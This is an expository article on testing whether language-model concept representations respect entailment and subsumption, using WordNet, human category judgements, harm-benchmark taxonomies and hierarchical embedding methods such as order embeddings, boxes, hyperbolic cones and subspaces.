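# Testing whether learned concept representations respect entailment and subsumption

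## What it means for one concept to fall under another

A broader concept subsumes a narrower one when it covers everything the narrower one covers. Taxonomies of animals, diseases and library books use this relation, called subsumption, and so do the lists AI companies use to sort requests to their models. For example, a phishing request, such as one for an email that tricks people into handing over their bank passwords, is a kind of fraud request, and a fraud request is a kind of harmful request. If the narrower concept applies to something, the broader one must apply too, a rule called entailment. Anyone who knows that a request asks for phishing can therefore conclude that it is harmful.

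Interpretability research, the study of what neural networks compute internally, has found patterns inside language models that are associated with many concepts, and developers build detectors and editing tools on those patterns. Developers often assume that the patterns nest the way the concepts do, so that a detector for "harmful" will automatically flag phishing. This may hold for some models but not others. Testing it requires a definition of nesting for numerical representations, and there are several, which can give different results for the same model.

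### The order of concepts

Relations between concepts are named as in a family tree. The broader concept is the parent, the narrower one its child, two children of one parent are siblings, and everything above a concept is its ancestor. For example, fraud is a child of "harmful," the parent of phishing, and a sibling of requests for violence. People construct the tree, which researchers call the reference hierarchy, and it is not the same in all published taxonomies of harm.

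The notation $A \sqsubseteq B$ means that A falls under B. Subsumption is a partial order, which means that it is reflexive (every concept falls under itself), antisymmetric (if A and B fall under each other, they are the same concept) and transitive (if phishing falls under fraud and fraud falls under "harmful", then phishing falls under "harmful"). The order is partial because some concepts are not ordered relative to each other; for example, neither fraud nor violence falls under the other. Other relations are also transitive, and *Order Embeddings from Merged Ontologies using Sketching* (2021) mentions "part of" and "causes". Tokyo is part of Japan and Japan is part of Asia, but Tokyo is not a kind of Japan. Some experiments on language models use both "kind of" and "part of" hierarchies.

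There are two ways to say what a concept is. Its extension is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is the set of attributes that define it. The distinction in this form goes back to a logic textbook that Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole published in 1662. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Port Royal Logic* (2014) explains, the two run in opposite directions: adding an attribute shrinks the set of things that qualify. The intension of "mammal" includes that of "animal", while the extension of "animal" includes that of "mammal". In the same way a fraud request has whatever makes a request harmful plus deception for gain, and phishing adds the impersonation of a trusted sender. If each intension lists every attribute that all the instances share, then

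$$A \sqsubseteq B \iff \mathrm{ext}(A) \subseteq \mathrm{ext}(B) \iff \mathrm{int}(B) \subseteq \mathrm{int}(A).$$

Good attribute lists are hard to write. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) gives as an example "bird" (can fly, has feathers, lays eggs) and "eagle" (all of these, and can hunt), but the first list excludes penguins, which are birds that cannot fly.

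### Concepts as points, directions and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. These numbers can be treated as coordinates, so that each token is a point in activation space. Experiments that need one point for a whole text often use the last token's activation.

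A concept direction is a vector in this space along which researchers suppose the concept grows stronger. The easiest way to get one is to take the difference in means, which is the average activation over texts about the concept minus the average over other texts. Gangloff (2026) notes in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* that earlier work applied this method to refusal, emotions and character traits. Researchers can steer a model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it generates text.

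A linear probe is a classifier that learns a direction $w$ and a threshold $t$ from labelled examples, and fires on an activation $a$ when $w \cdot a > t$. The dot product measures how far the activation extends along the direction. The probe fires in a half-space, which is the region on one side of a flat boundary. Two probes with the same direction but different thresholds can fire on very different sets of texts.

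A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into feature strengths $f(x) = \sigma(W^e(x-b))$, where $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W^d f(x) + b$. Each column of $W^d$ is one feature's direction. People then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Standard training does not impose a hierarchy on the features.

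### Why cosine similarity cannot express subsumption

The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It stays the same when $u$ and $v$ are exchanged, so it cannot by itself determine whether one concept falls under another. If A counted as falling under B whenever their cosine exceeded 0.7, and phishing fell under fraud by this rule, then fraud would also fall under phishing. Every fraud request would be a phishing request, and by antisymmetry the two would be the same concept. The rule is also not transitive. Vectors at 0, 40 and 80 degrees have a cosine of 0.77 between neighbours and 0.17 between the ends, so the first concept would fall under the second and the second under the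 third, but the first would not fall under the third.

In *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015) learned a vector for each of 82,192 concepts in WordNet, a lexical database that records which English words name kinds of which others. They used the vectors to distinguish true parent–child and ancestor pairs from false ones. Cosine distance, which ignores the order of the pair, got 84.2% right, while a penalty that depends on the order got 90.6%. Chaining the known pairs by transitivity, with no learning, got 88.2%. The 84.2% overstates how well cosine captures subsumption, because the false pairs were made by replacing one member of a true pair with a random concept, so it was mostly enough to detect that two words were related. If the false pairs had been the true ones reversed, cosine would have scored exactly 50%. *Hierarchical Density Order Embeddings*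 (2018) reports a similar pattern, with a symmetric measure doing quite well on this task and much worse on one that grades how strongly one word entails another.

Vectors can still encode which concept is the parent through their lengths, which cosine ignores. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports a mean cosine of about 0.72 between parent and child concepts, such as mammal and dog, and that the step from parent to child is roughly perpendicular to the parent. If both held exactly for a single pair with parent vector $p$ and child vector $c$, then $p \cdot (c-p) = 0$ would give $p \cdot c = \lVert p\rVert^2$, and the cosine would equal $\lVert p\rVert / \lVert c\rVert$. The parent's vector would then be 0.72 times as long as the child's. Swapping parent and child would break the perpendicularity but leave the cosine unchanged.

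Distance in the tree, like cosine, is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two concepts falls under the other. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words closer together in WordNet occur near each other more often, and they derived much of the tree-like layout of word vectors from that fact. But how often two words occur together does not depend on which is listed first. Distances alone determine how a tree branches, but not which node is the root.

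Gangloff tested whether difference-in-means vectors capture the direction of subsumption, using mathematics because its inclusions are exact. For example, every abelian group is a group by definition. The test measured how far texts about one structure reach along another structure's vector, relative to that structure's own texts. This ratio can differ between the two directions, so the measure could have detected an asymmetry. The ratio fell with distance, in one model from 0.42 for ancestors three steps away to 0.26 for those five steps away. But when an ancestor was compared with an unrelated structure at the same distance, the ancestor had the higher ratio in only 49 to 55% of comparisons across four models, which is about chance. Texts about the child also did not reliably reach further along the parent's vector than texts about the parent reached along the child's (54 to 59%, with chance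 inside every error interval).

Gangloff also trained a probe to separate true statements of the form "x is a c" from near misses, where the object belongs to the parent structure but not to the child. The probe's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random near miss, was about 0.85 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion one. Another difference in means, which averaged activations at the word naming the object in a yes-or-no question, reached 0.82 to 0.89 at telling members of a structure from non-members. On ordinary texts, however, it got at most two of the six hardest contrasts right. So the usual recipe loses information that the network has, which is a problem because a good deal of safety research relies on that recipe.

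### Four senses of "respecting the hierarchy"

Similarity is not an adequate test of whether one concept falls under another. The literature contains at least four requirements that could be tested instead, and a model can meet one without meeting the next.

*Region containment* is the most literal definition. Each concept has a region of activation space, and the child concept's region must lie inside the parent's. Xiong builds these regions from attributes. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, which define a half-space, and a concept's region is the intersection of its attributes' half-spaces. A child has all of its parent's attributes and some more, so its region lies inside the parent's.

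*Activation implication* concerns features that are on or off. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, require that a parent feature be active on every input where its child is active. For example, "tennis" must be on wherever "tennis racket" is on. A racket is not a kind of tennis, but they deliberately allow such looser relations. Their score is the share of the child's active inputs on which the parent is also active. Activation implication is one of several requirements they set, and another is that the parent's activation should usually be at least as strong as the child's.

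*Sibling neutrality* requires that steering toward a concept leave the relative probabilities of its subordinate concepts unchanged. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) define concepts by sets of tokens and count one as subordinate to another if its set lies inside the other's. Moving along the direction for "animal" should make the model more likely to produce an animal word without changing the probability of a mammal word relative to a bird word. If mammal words became more likely relative to bird words, the direction would be a blend of "animal" and "mammal".

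*Ancestor consistency* means that when an edit changes an item's direct parent, the levels above match the new parent. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested this by changing only a place's direct parent inside a model and then querying it about the higher levels. In one successful case, they moved the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, and the model's top answers changed from Western Asia to Northern Africa one level above the country and from Asia to Africa two levels above. Ancestors shared by the old and new parents should not change, so if an edit moves Tokyo from Japan to China, the answers should still be Eastern Asia and Asia.

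A toy model with two coordinates, harm and deceit, shows how these can differ. Bomb-making instructions are at (3, 0), a fake invoice is at (2, 2) and a phishing email is at (3, 3). "Harmful" is the region where harm is at least 1, and "fraud" is the region where harm and deceit are both at least 1. The harmful region therefore contains every point in the fraud region, not just these examples.

Suppose an SAE trained on the same activations learns a "harmful" feature pointing along (1, 0) and a "fraud" feature along (1, 1). The fake invoice is twice the fraud feature. Since training favours using few features, "harmful" stays off and activation implication fails, which researchers call feature absorption. Suppose also that the model's log-odds of writing about fraud rather than violence equal harm plus deceit. Each added unit of harm then multiplies the odds of fraud over violence by $e$,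 about 2.7, so sibling neutrality fails too. Finally, suppose someone edits the phishing email so that the model treats it as material for staff security training, a child of "legitimate work". The edit sets deceit to zero and raises a third coordinate for training material. The email leaves the fraud region, but its harm coordinate is still 3 and "harmful" still applies, so the change has not reached the ancestor.

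Conversely, steering can be neutral even when the probes violate subsumption. Suppose the log-odds of fraud over violence depend only on deceit, so steering along harm leaves them unchanged. If the threshold of the "harmful" probe is then raised from 1 to 2.5 without changing its direction, the fake invoice counts as fraud but not as harmful.

In a real SAE, Cao and colleagues found a feature that responded to words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", but also activated weakly whenever another feature responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". By activation implication, the political feature is a perfect child of the time feature, even though it has nothing to do with time. They conclude that activation implication is necessary but not sufficient for a parent–child relation.

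### What depends on it for safety

A company that monitors its model with a linear probe for "harmful", trained on requests about weapons, drugs and violence, is relying on region containment for every other kind of harm. If phishing requests fall on the wrong side of the probe's boundary, the monitor will miss them, and tests on the training categories won't reveal the problem because the probe can classify all of those correctly. If the company instead monitors an SAE feature labelled "harmful", it needs activation implication, and the toy invoice shows how the broad feature might stay off precisely when a case of fraud is very clear.

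A developer who edits a model to suppress "harmful" wants to suppress fraud, violence and other kinds of harm too. Editing the broad direction may leave a child concept such as fraud intact if the model can still produce phishing emails through a fraud direction that the edit didn't change. Without sibling neutrality, the edit might also lead to less violence but proportionally more fraud. Grandien and colleagues point out that with an unordered set of features, steering means finding and updating many concepts at once; a sound hierarchy would let the developer make one change at the top. A successful reading test does not show that this single change would work. In one of the four models that Sakata and colleagues studied, Qwen3 14B, they could often read an item's parent from the activations, but pushing along the same directions barely changed the model's answer.

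Gangloff's test was possible because group theory defines exactly which structures include which. Safety concepts such as "harmful" and "deceptive" have no definition that exact, and Gangloff worries that a vector for such a concept may miss part of it without anyone being able to tell.

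## The reference hierarchies that tests rely on

Where no exact definition exists, tests usually take the reference hierarchy for everyday concepts from WordNet and the one for harmful requests from a safety benchmark's category list. Both sources contain errors and debatable choices, so a model whose representations don't match the hierarchy may still be correct.

### WordNet

WordNet's basic unit is the synset, a set of words that share a meaning, such as "person", "individual" and "someone". A word with several meanings appears in several synsets. Koeva and Hristov (2023), in *Resolving Multiple Hyperonymy*, counted 82,114 noun synsets in version 3.0. Most of them have an is-a link to a more general synset. These links are transitive, and every chain of them ends at "entity". About 7,700 synsets have only an "instance of" link, which marks individual things such as Tokyo.

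Some synsets have more than one parent, so WordNet is not strictly a tree. Koeva and Hristov found 1,421 of these among the nouns, under 2% of all noun synsets, including one with five parents. "Person" has two parents, "organism" and "causal agent", and every kind of person inherits both. Koeva and Hristov argue that a concept should have only one true parent and that the extra links usually express something else, most often a function or a characteristic. On this view a spoon is a kind of cutlery, and "container" describes what it is used for. The dispute hardly matters for entailment, because a spoon is both cutlery and a container, and a partial order allows several parents. But if a test assumes a tree and requires the regions for "cutlery" and "container" not to overlap, it will count a correctly placed spoon as an error.

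WordNet also contains plain mistakes. *HyperLex* (Vulić, Gerz and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of "silly", which WordNet lists as a kind of "child".

Language models take words as input, so researchers have to turn synsets into word lists. Park and colleagues collected the words below a synset and treated them as the concept's extension. Vulić and colleagues instead built a list of word pairs from a database in which people had written the first word that came to mind for each of 5,000 cues. They removed pairs that only one or two people had produced, along with multi-word phrases and proper names. They then looked up how WordNet relates the words in each remaining pair, sampled pairs from each relation, and kept a pair only if most of their human checkers agreed with WordNet. Finally, they added random unrelated pairs, and reversed pairs such as vehicle–motorcycle, which have the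 same cosine similarity as the originals.

Any such list loses information about meanings. WordNet's *wnstats* page lists 15,935 nouns with more than one sense, averaging 2.8 senses each. For example, a tower crane is a crane, and a crane is a bird, but a tower crane is not a bird. The two links are true for different senses of "crane", so a model that rejects the conclusion has made no mistake.

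### Graded judgements

Vulić and colleagues had more than 600 native English speakers rate their 2,616 pairs, with at least ten ratings per pair. The raters used a slider to answer "Is X a type of Y?", and the rescaled averages run from 0 to 10. Motorcycle scored 9.85 as a type of vehicle, while vehicle scored 1.09 as a type of motorcycle. The average correlation between two raters' rankings was about 0.85, which is high for this kind of data.

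The direction is less clear for some abstract concepts. Fraud as a type of deception scored 9.52, but deception as a type of fraud scored 8.17. Raters got the direction right for 94% of the pairs they saw in both orders. Still, a model that barely distinguishes "fraud is deception" from "deception is fraud" may be reproducing how people judge those two words.

The ratings are less suited to testing entailment because they mix membership with typicality. Mayor as a type of person scored 6.67, and gate as a type of door scored 6.53. Every mayor is a person, so the first score presumably reflects that mayors are not typical examples of people, while it is debatable whether a gate is a door. Vulić and colleagues deliberately left the two mixed to keep the question simple. But converting the scores into yes-or-no labels with a threshold of 7 would wrongly label mayor as not a type of person.

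Category membership remains vague even when people are asked about it directly. In *Natural categories* (1978), thirty college students decided in two separate sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. They agreed that chairs are furniture and that cucumbers are not. For intermediate cases such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often with their own earlier answers.

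### Intransitive judgements

People's category judgements sometimes violate the transitivity that subsumption requires. Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, asked 20 students whether objects such as car seats were chairs, whether chairs were furniture, and whether the objects were furniture. In the cases where a student accepted the middle category, such as chairs, as furniture, 22% of the judgements were intransitive. For example, a student would say that a car seat is a chair and that chairs are furniture, but that a car seat is not furniture. A second experiment with 22 students and eight broad categories found a rate of 21%. The rate ranged from 2% for saws as tools to 44% for knives as kitchen utensils, where a rifle bayonet was among the items that produced intransitive judgements.

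Hampton picked the items to produce intransitivity, aiming for about 25%, so these rates do not estimate how often it occurs in ordinary life. The experiments do show that it happens consistently and that people do not treat it as a mistake to correct. In the second experiment, the students rated statements such as "knives are kitchen utensils" again after judging the counterexamples, and they were just as confident as before. Hampton concludes that people take such a statement to mean that knives are typically kitchen utensils, not that all of them are.

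Ambiguous words could explain the intransitive answers for at most about half of the objects Hampton checked, which were the 44 that had divided the students most evenly. A car headlight may be a "lamp" in one sense, while a lamp is furniture in another. If so, students who kept to a single sense should have denied that the headlight was a lamp. Among the answers that were not intransitive, students rejected the object from both categories 230 times, as ambiguity would predict, but accepted it in both 232 times.

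Hampton attributes this to similarity. A car seat resembles a chair because it has a back and people sit on it, and a chair resembles furniture because it has legs and stands in a home. These resemblances rest on different features, so a car seat may not resemble furniture much. The vectors at 0, 40 and 80 degrees failed in the same way. In later work, Hampton describes such categories as clusters whose centres people agree on but whose boundaries they may dispute.

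HyperLex gives some idea of how often chains might break, because frequent breaks should make ratings fall as the ancestor gets further away. Noun ratings rise, from 7.99 for direct parents to 8.62 for ancestors at least four steps up, although the way Vulić and colleagues sampled the pairs may favour typical examples at long distances. Verb ratings fall from 7.49 to 5.12. Harm categories mostly concern actions, such as stealing or harassing, so the verb ratings may be the better guide to them.

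### Three harm taxonomies

The MIT AI Risk Repository has collected over 1,700 risks from many separate frameworks, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). Three of the lists of AI harms used to test chatbots show how much such lists can differ.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents the benchmark of MLCommons, a nonprofit industry association. The benchmark has 12 hazards in three groups: five physical, five nonphysical and two "contextual", meaning harmful only in some settings. *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) has three levels: 6 domains, 16 tasks and 66 categories. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) introduces CatQA, also known as CategoricalHarmfulQA, which is based on the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibited in their policies. Its 550 questions are divided into 11 categories, each with five subcategories of ten questions.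 Researchers have since trained probes for kinds of harm on CatQA, and *Safe Transformer* (2026) uses it as a benchmark.

By the published definitions, three requests would go in these places:

| Request | AILuminate | SALAD-Bench | CatQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a phishing email to steal bank passwords | Nonviolent crimes (nonphysical) | No phishing category; scams, financial fraud or cyber attack, all under malicious use | Phishing, under fraud/deception |
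| Explain how to make an illegal gun at home | Nonviolent crimes (nonphysical) | Weapon generation and transportation, under malicious use | Weapon, under illegal activity, or weapon making, under physical harm |
| Suggest lawful ways for a retiree to pay less tax | Specialized advice (contextual) | No matching category | Tax planning, under tailored financial advice |

The taxonomies conflict most clearly on the gun request. It can fall under "physical harm" in CatQA, but in AILuminate it belongs to a group that Ghosh and colleagues define as unlikely to cause physical harm. A researcher testing whether a model places gun-making under physical harm could report success or failure for the same activations, depending on the taxonomy.

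A single taxonomy can also contain conflicts. In CatQA, "financial fraud" is a child of "economic harm" rather than "fraud/deception". Li and colleagues list financial fraud and terrorism under illegal activities in their written definitions, but their full table puts financial fraud under fraud and terrorism under toxic content.

### Why harm categories differ from animal kinds

A dog is always a mammal, but whether a request is harmful can depend on what the requester plans to do and which country they are in.

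Requests on the same topic can be harmful or harmless depending on their intent. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) describes using GPT-4 to make harmless counterparts of CatQA questions with as few changes as possible. Someone can ask how to write a phishing email or how to recognize one. Requests for help with phishing are a kind of harmful request, but not all requests about phishing are. A "phishing" concept built from a list of words about phishing should therefore fail a test of whether it falls under "harmful request".

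Other categories depend on facts outside the text. In AILuminate, a verifiably false and damaging claim about a living person is defamation, while the same claim about someone who died at least 25 years ago is acceptable. Law and politics also vary by country. *STAR-1* (2025), a safety-training dataset, leaves out borderline cases such as political topics that countries handle differently.

Some categories are matters of policy. Under AILuminate's rules, financial advice is unacceptable without a disclaimer and acceptable with one, and a company can switch off the sexual-content category if its product is meant for adults. Ordinary tax planning is lawful, and CatQA counts it as harmful only because Bhardwaj and colleagues filed it under tailored financial advice, which their source policies restricted. Their sample question for it is about exploiting loopholes or avoiding reporting requirements,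 which is more suspect than the label, so a test that uses the label could give a different answer from one that uses the questions. The label "adult-themed humor" has a similar mismatch, since its sample question is about drugging someone for sex without consent.

Harm categories also overlap much more than animal kinds do. *AILuminate*'s predecessor, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), aimed for mutually exclusive categories. In version 1.0, Ghosh and colleagues accept that a response can violate several categories at once, and ask annotators only whether it violates any. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, replaces the single tree with separate lists for the source of the risk, the way the agent fails and the resulting harm. Annotators must still choose one main label from each list, so the data don't record some of the overlap.

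Practical needs also shape the upper levels. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges the 12 AILuminate hazards into seven categories so that each has enough training examples. Such a parent category may exist because of the size of a dataset, and there is little reason to expect a model to have a matching representation.

### Reading a failed test

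If a probe for "physical harm" misses many requests about home-made guns, the model may lack a general representation of physical harm. The taxonomy may instead be wrong to put those requests under physical harm, or the model may have a different hierarchy, in which gun-making belongs with drug production and smuggling.

Human annotators can check the taxonomy, but they need to judge individual requests because people can accept a general statement and still reject particular cases. Hampton's students agreed that knives are kitchen utensils but denied that particular knives were. If nearly all the annotators say that the missed requests involve physical harm, the fault lies with the model or the probe. If they are divided, the failure is weak evidence about the model. It also helps to compare the probe's misses with the annotators' judgments one by one. If annotators put 80 of 100 gun requests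 under physical harm and the probe fires on those same 80, its containment score is 80%, even though it agrees with the annotators on every request.

High agreement is weaker evidence for a hierarchy when annotators only apply a scheme they were given. Li and colleagues report that their labels matched human ones 94.3% of the time. Four of the paper's authors checked a sample of 458 questions, judging whether each question was unsafe and whether its lowest-level category was right, and met to settle disagreements. These judgments do not establish that the categories belong under their tasks and domains, which a test of subsumption requires.

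Researchers can distinguish a missing hierarchy from a different one by testing every plausible parent of a concept. If the gun requests lie outside the model's region for "physical harm" but inside its region for "illegal activity", the model groups them in one of the two ways that CatQA allows. If they lie outside the regions for all the plausible parents, a missing hierarchy is more likely. Researchers should choose the candidate parents before the test and include unrelated categories for comparison, because with enough candidates one will contain the requests by chance, and a large enough region will contain almost anything.

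## Embedding spaces trained so that one region contains another

Since 2015, researchers have designed spaces in which training places each concept's region inside that of its parent in a taxonomy. Each design needs a geometric object to represent a concept, a rule for when one object contains another, and usually a penalty for true parent-child pairs that break the rule. The resulting position or shape of a concept is called its embedding.

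### Order embeddings

Vendrov and colleagues, whose WordNet scores appeared earlier, represent a concept as a vector with no negative coordinates. A falls under B when A's vector is at least as large as B's in every coordinate:

$$A \sqsubseteq B \iff a_i \ge b_i \ \text{for every } i.$$

B's region is therefore every point at or beyond $b$ in all coordinates. The origin is the most general concept, because its region is the whole space. The penalty for a pair that should be ordered is

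$$E(a,b) = \lVert \max(0,\, b-a) \rVert^2,$$

which is zero exactly when the rule holds. Training lowers it for true pairs and pushes it above a margin for false ones. Without the false pairs, putting every concept at the same point would be a perfect solution.

Suppose "harmful" is embedded at (1, 0), fraud at (1, 1) and phishing at (2, 3). Phishing falls under fraud because 2 ≥ 1 and 3 ≥ 1, and fraud falls under "harmful" because 1 ≥ 1 and 1 ≥ 0. Phishing must also fall under "harmful", because "at least as large" is transitive. Swapping phishing and fraud raises the penalty from 0 to 1² + 2² = 5, so the penalty distinguishes parent from child.

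This guarantee covers only the exact rule. In the WordNet test, Vendrov and colleagues counted a pair as ordered when its penalty was below a threshold, and a relation defined this way need not be transitive. For example, with the points 0, 0.3 and 0.6 on a line, placing 0 under 0.3 gives a penalty of 0.09, as does placing 0.3 under 0.6, but placing 0 under 0.6 gives a penalty of 0.36. With a threshold of 0.1, the first two pairs count as ordered and the third does not.

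Two coordinates also soon become too few to avoid false relations as concepts are added. If cyber attacks are at (2, 0) and violence is at (3, 0), violence becomes a kind of cyber attack. When Vendrov and colleagues placed a small part of WordNet in two dimensions, every true pair came out right, but two false ones appeared. They used 50 dimensions for the whole of WordNet.

Another problem is that any two of these regions overlap, however many dimensions are added. The point (3, 1), for example, lies under both fraud and violence. This overlap matters when regions stand for probabilities. *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures* (Vilnis, Li and colleagues, 2018) discusses an earlier version of order embeddings in which a concept's probability is $e^{-\sum_i a_i}$. With this formula, fraud in the example has a probability of 0.14 overall and 0.37 among violent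 requests. Vilnis and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of such probabilities, one concept can never make another less likely, so learning that something is a plant could not lower the probability that it is a dog.

### Boxes

Their remedy is to close the region on the far side. A concept becomes a box inside a unit cube, with a lowest and a highest value in each dimension, and A falls under B when A's box lies inside B's. The volume of a box is the concept's probability, so

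$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(A \cap B)}{\mathrm{vol}(A)},$$

which equals 1 when A's box is inside B's. The same chain could look like this in two dimensions, with two more concepts added:

| Concept | Box | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | [0, 0.8] × [0, 0.5] | 0.40 |
| Fraud | [0, 0.4] × [0, 0.5] | 0.20 |
| Cyber attack | [0.2, 0.8] × [0, 0.3] | 0.18 |
| Phishing | [0.2, 0.4] × [0.1, 0.3] | 0.04 |
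| Violence | [0.5, 0.8] × [0.35, 0.5] | 0.045 |

Phishing lies inside fraud and fraud lies inside "harmful", so phishing lies inside "harmful" and all three conditional probabilities are 1. In the other direction, the probability that a fraud request is phishing is 0.04/0.20 = 0.2. The phishing box lies in the overlap between fraud and cyber attack, so phishing has two parents here, neither of which contains the other. The violence box does not overlap the fraud box, so the probability of fraud given violence is now zero.

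Boxes are harder to train because when two boxes are apart, a small movement leaves their overlap at zero, so training gets no signal about which way to move them. Vilnis and colleagues therefore use a substitute penalty that shrinks the smallest box enclosing both until they meet. *FALCON* (Mei, Mao and colleagues, 2022) instead smooths the volume formula, and it applies boxes to objects in photographs. Each object is a box with edges of 0.000001. The box for "white-eyed vireo", a bird, should lie inside the box for "vireo", so that any object in the inner box counts as both. This applies region containment to individual inputs, whereas the WordNet experiments only arrange the names of concepts.

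Boxes cannot represent every concept. The space outside a box is not a box, so "not fraud" has no embedding of its own, although its probability can be worked out from the volumes.

An asymmetric score can still order concepts inconsistently. Gaussian embeddings, for example, represent concepts as bell-shaped clouds and compare them with an asymmetric measure. In an example with five clouds from Vilnis and colleagues, linking each pair in the direction the measure favours creates a loop of three concepts. Linking each pair of boxes by whichever conditional probability is larger never creates a loop, provided no two boxes have the same volume.

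On Vendrov and colleagues' WordNet test, 50-dimensional boxes had an accuracy of 92.2%, and 50-dimensional order embeddings had 90.6%. A box uses two numbers per dimension, so the fairest comparison is with 100-dimensional probabilistic order embeddings, which had 91.7%. If the test has one false pair for each of its 4,000 true ones, the half-point difference is about the size of the sampling error. The ability to keep concepts apart therefore made little measurable difference, perhaps because the random false pairs were mostly easy.

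### Hyperbolic cones

If every node in a tree has two children, the tree has about a million nodes at depth 20. Suppose each level is placed one unit further from the centre, so that these nodes lie on a circle of radius 20. On a flat plane, the circle's circumference is about 126, so the nodes would be crowded. In a hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, it is $2\pi\sinh(20)$, about 1.5 billion. The circumference grows exponentially with radius, as the number of nodes does with depth. A hyperbolic plane can therefore hold any tree with as little distortion as desired, while flat space cannot do this for every tree, whatever its number of dimensions.

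Hyperbolic distance is still symmetric, so Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018), in *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings*, added cones. They work in the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space inside a ball of radius 1, in which distances stretch towards the edge. A concept is a point $x$, and its region is a cone that has its tip at $x$ and opens away from the centre. The angle between the cone's axis and its side is

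$$\psi(x) = \arcsin\!\left(K\,\frac{1-\lVert x\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert}\right).$$

With $K = 0.1$, this half-angle is 82 degrees at a distance of 0.1 from the centre, 9 degrees at 0.5 and 1.2 degrees at 0.9. General concepts therefore belong near the centre, where cones are wide. The penalty is the angle by which a child lies outside its parent's cone.

The formula follows from requiring the cones to nest, meaning that if a point lies inside a parent's cone, its own cone does too. Nesting implies that $\sin\psi(x)\cdot\lVert x\rVert/(1-\lVert x\rVert^2)$ cannot increase with distance from the centre. Holding it constant at $K$ gives the widest cones allowed, and Ganea and colleagues prove that these cones nest. Nesting also limits the half-angle to 90 degrees, so no cone covers the whole space, and points closer to the centre than about 0.099 have no cone.

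### Subspaces

Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2026), in *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, a method first released in 2025, represent a concept as a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the origin. Broader concepts have more dimensions, and a child's subspace lies inside its parent's. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the matrices that project vectors onto the two subspaces, the degree to which A lies inside B is

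$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(P_A P_B)}{\mathrm{Tr}(P_A)},$$

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If "harmful" has three dimensions and fraud is a plane inside it, fraud lies inside "harmful" to degree 2/2 = 1, and "harmful" lies inside fraud to degree 2/3. Training penalises true pairs whose score is too low and false pairs whose score is too high.

A subspace's number of dimensions cannot change gradually, so Moreira and colleagues give each direction a weight between 0 and 1. This makes exact containment impossible. If all of a concept's directions have weight 0.83, the concept lies inside itself only to degree 0.83. Containment is transitive for exact subspaces but only approximately so for the trained ones.

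Subspaces have a form of negation. "Not fraud" is the subspace of all directions perpendicular to the fraud subspace. A vector that combines a fraud direction with a perpendicular one lies in neither subspace, so "not fraud" does not include everything outside fraud.

Moreira and colleagues tested this on sentences from SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs that people labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. The first sentence's subspace should lie inside that of any sentence it entails. All three methods they compared started from the same pretrained language model. Subspaces separated entailment from the other two labels with 91.9% accuracy, while boxes and ordinary vectors with a small classifier both reached 91.7%. Order embeddings had scored 88.6% in 2015, using a much older kind of network. The geometry made almost no difference on this task, but it mattered more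 when the second sentence combined one statement with the negation of another. Subspaces ranked a random entailed example above a random contradicted one about 90 to 96% of the time, compared with 49 to 69% for ordinary vectors, which handled negation by subtraction. That test had only 600 pairs, written with a language model's help.

Subspaces did best on WordNet when training included every pair, recovering the noun hierarchy with an average precision of 98.6%, against 95.1% for ordinary vectors. This result needs more caution because the evaluation ranked pairs by $\mathrm{Tr}(P_A P_B)$, which is symmetric and so ignores which noun is the parent.

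### Comparing the models on the same task

Ganea and colleagues also set a WordNet task that later papers reused. Models always train on the direct parent–child links, and sometimes on a share of the more distant ancestor pairs. They are tested on other distant pairs, with ten false pairs for each true one. Moreira and colleagues collected the following F1 scores, which combine the share of true pairs a model finds with the share of pairs it labels true that are correct. The column headers give the percentage of distant pairs added to training. Umbral half-spaces are another hyperbolic design.

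| Model | Dimensions | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order embeddings | 10 | 43.0 | 69.7 | 79.4 | 84.1 |
| Hyperbolic cones | 10 | 32.4 | 84.9 | 90.8 | 93.8 |
| Umbral half-spaces | 10 | 52.2 | 89.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 |
| Subspaces | 64 | 49.0 | 93.6 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| Subspaces | 128 | 53.4 | 94.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |

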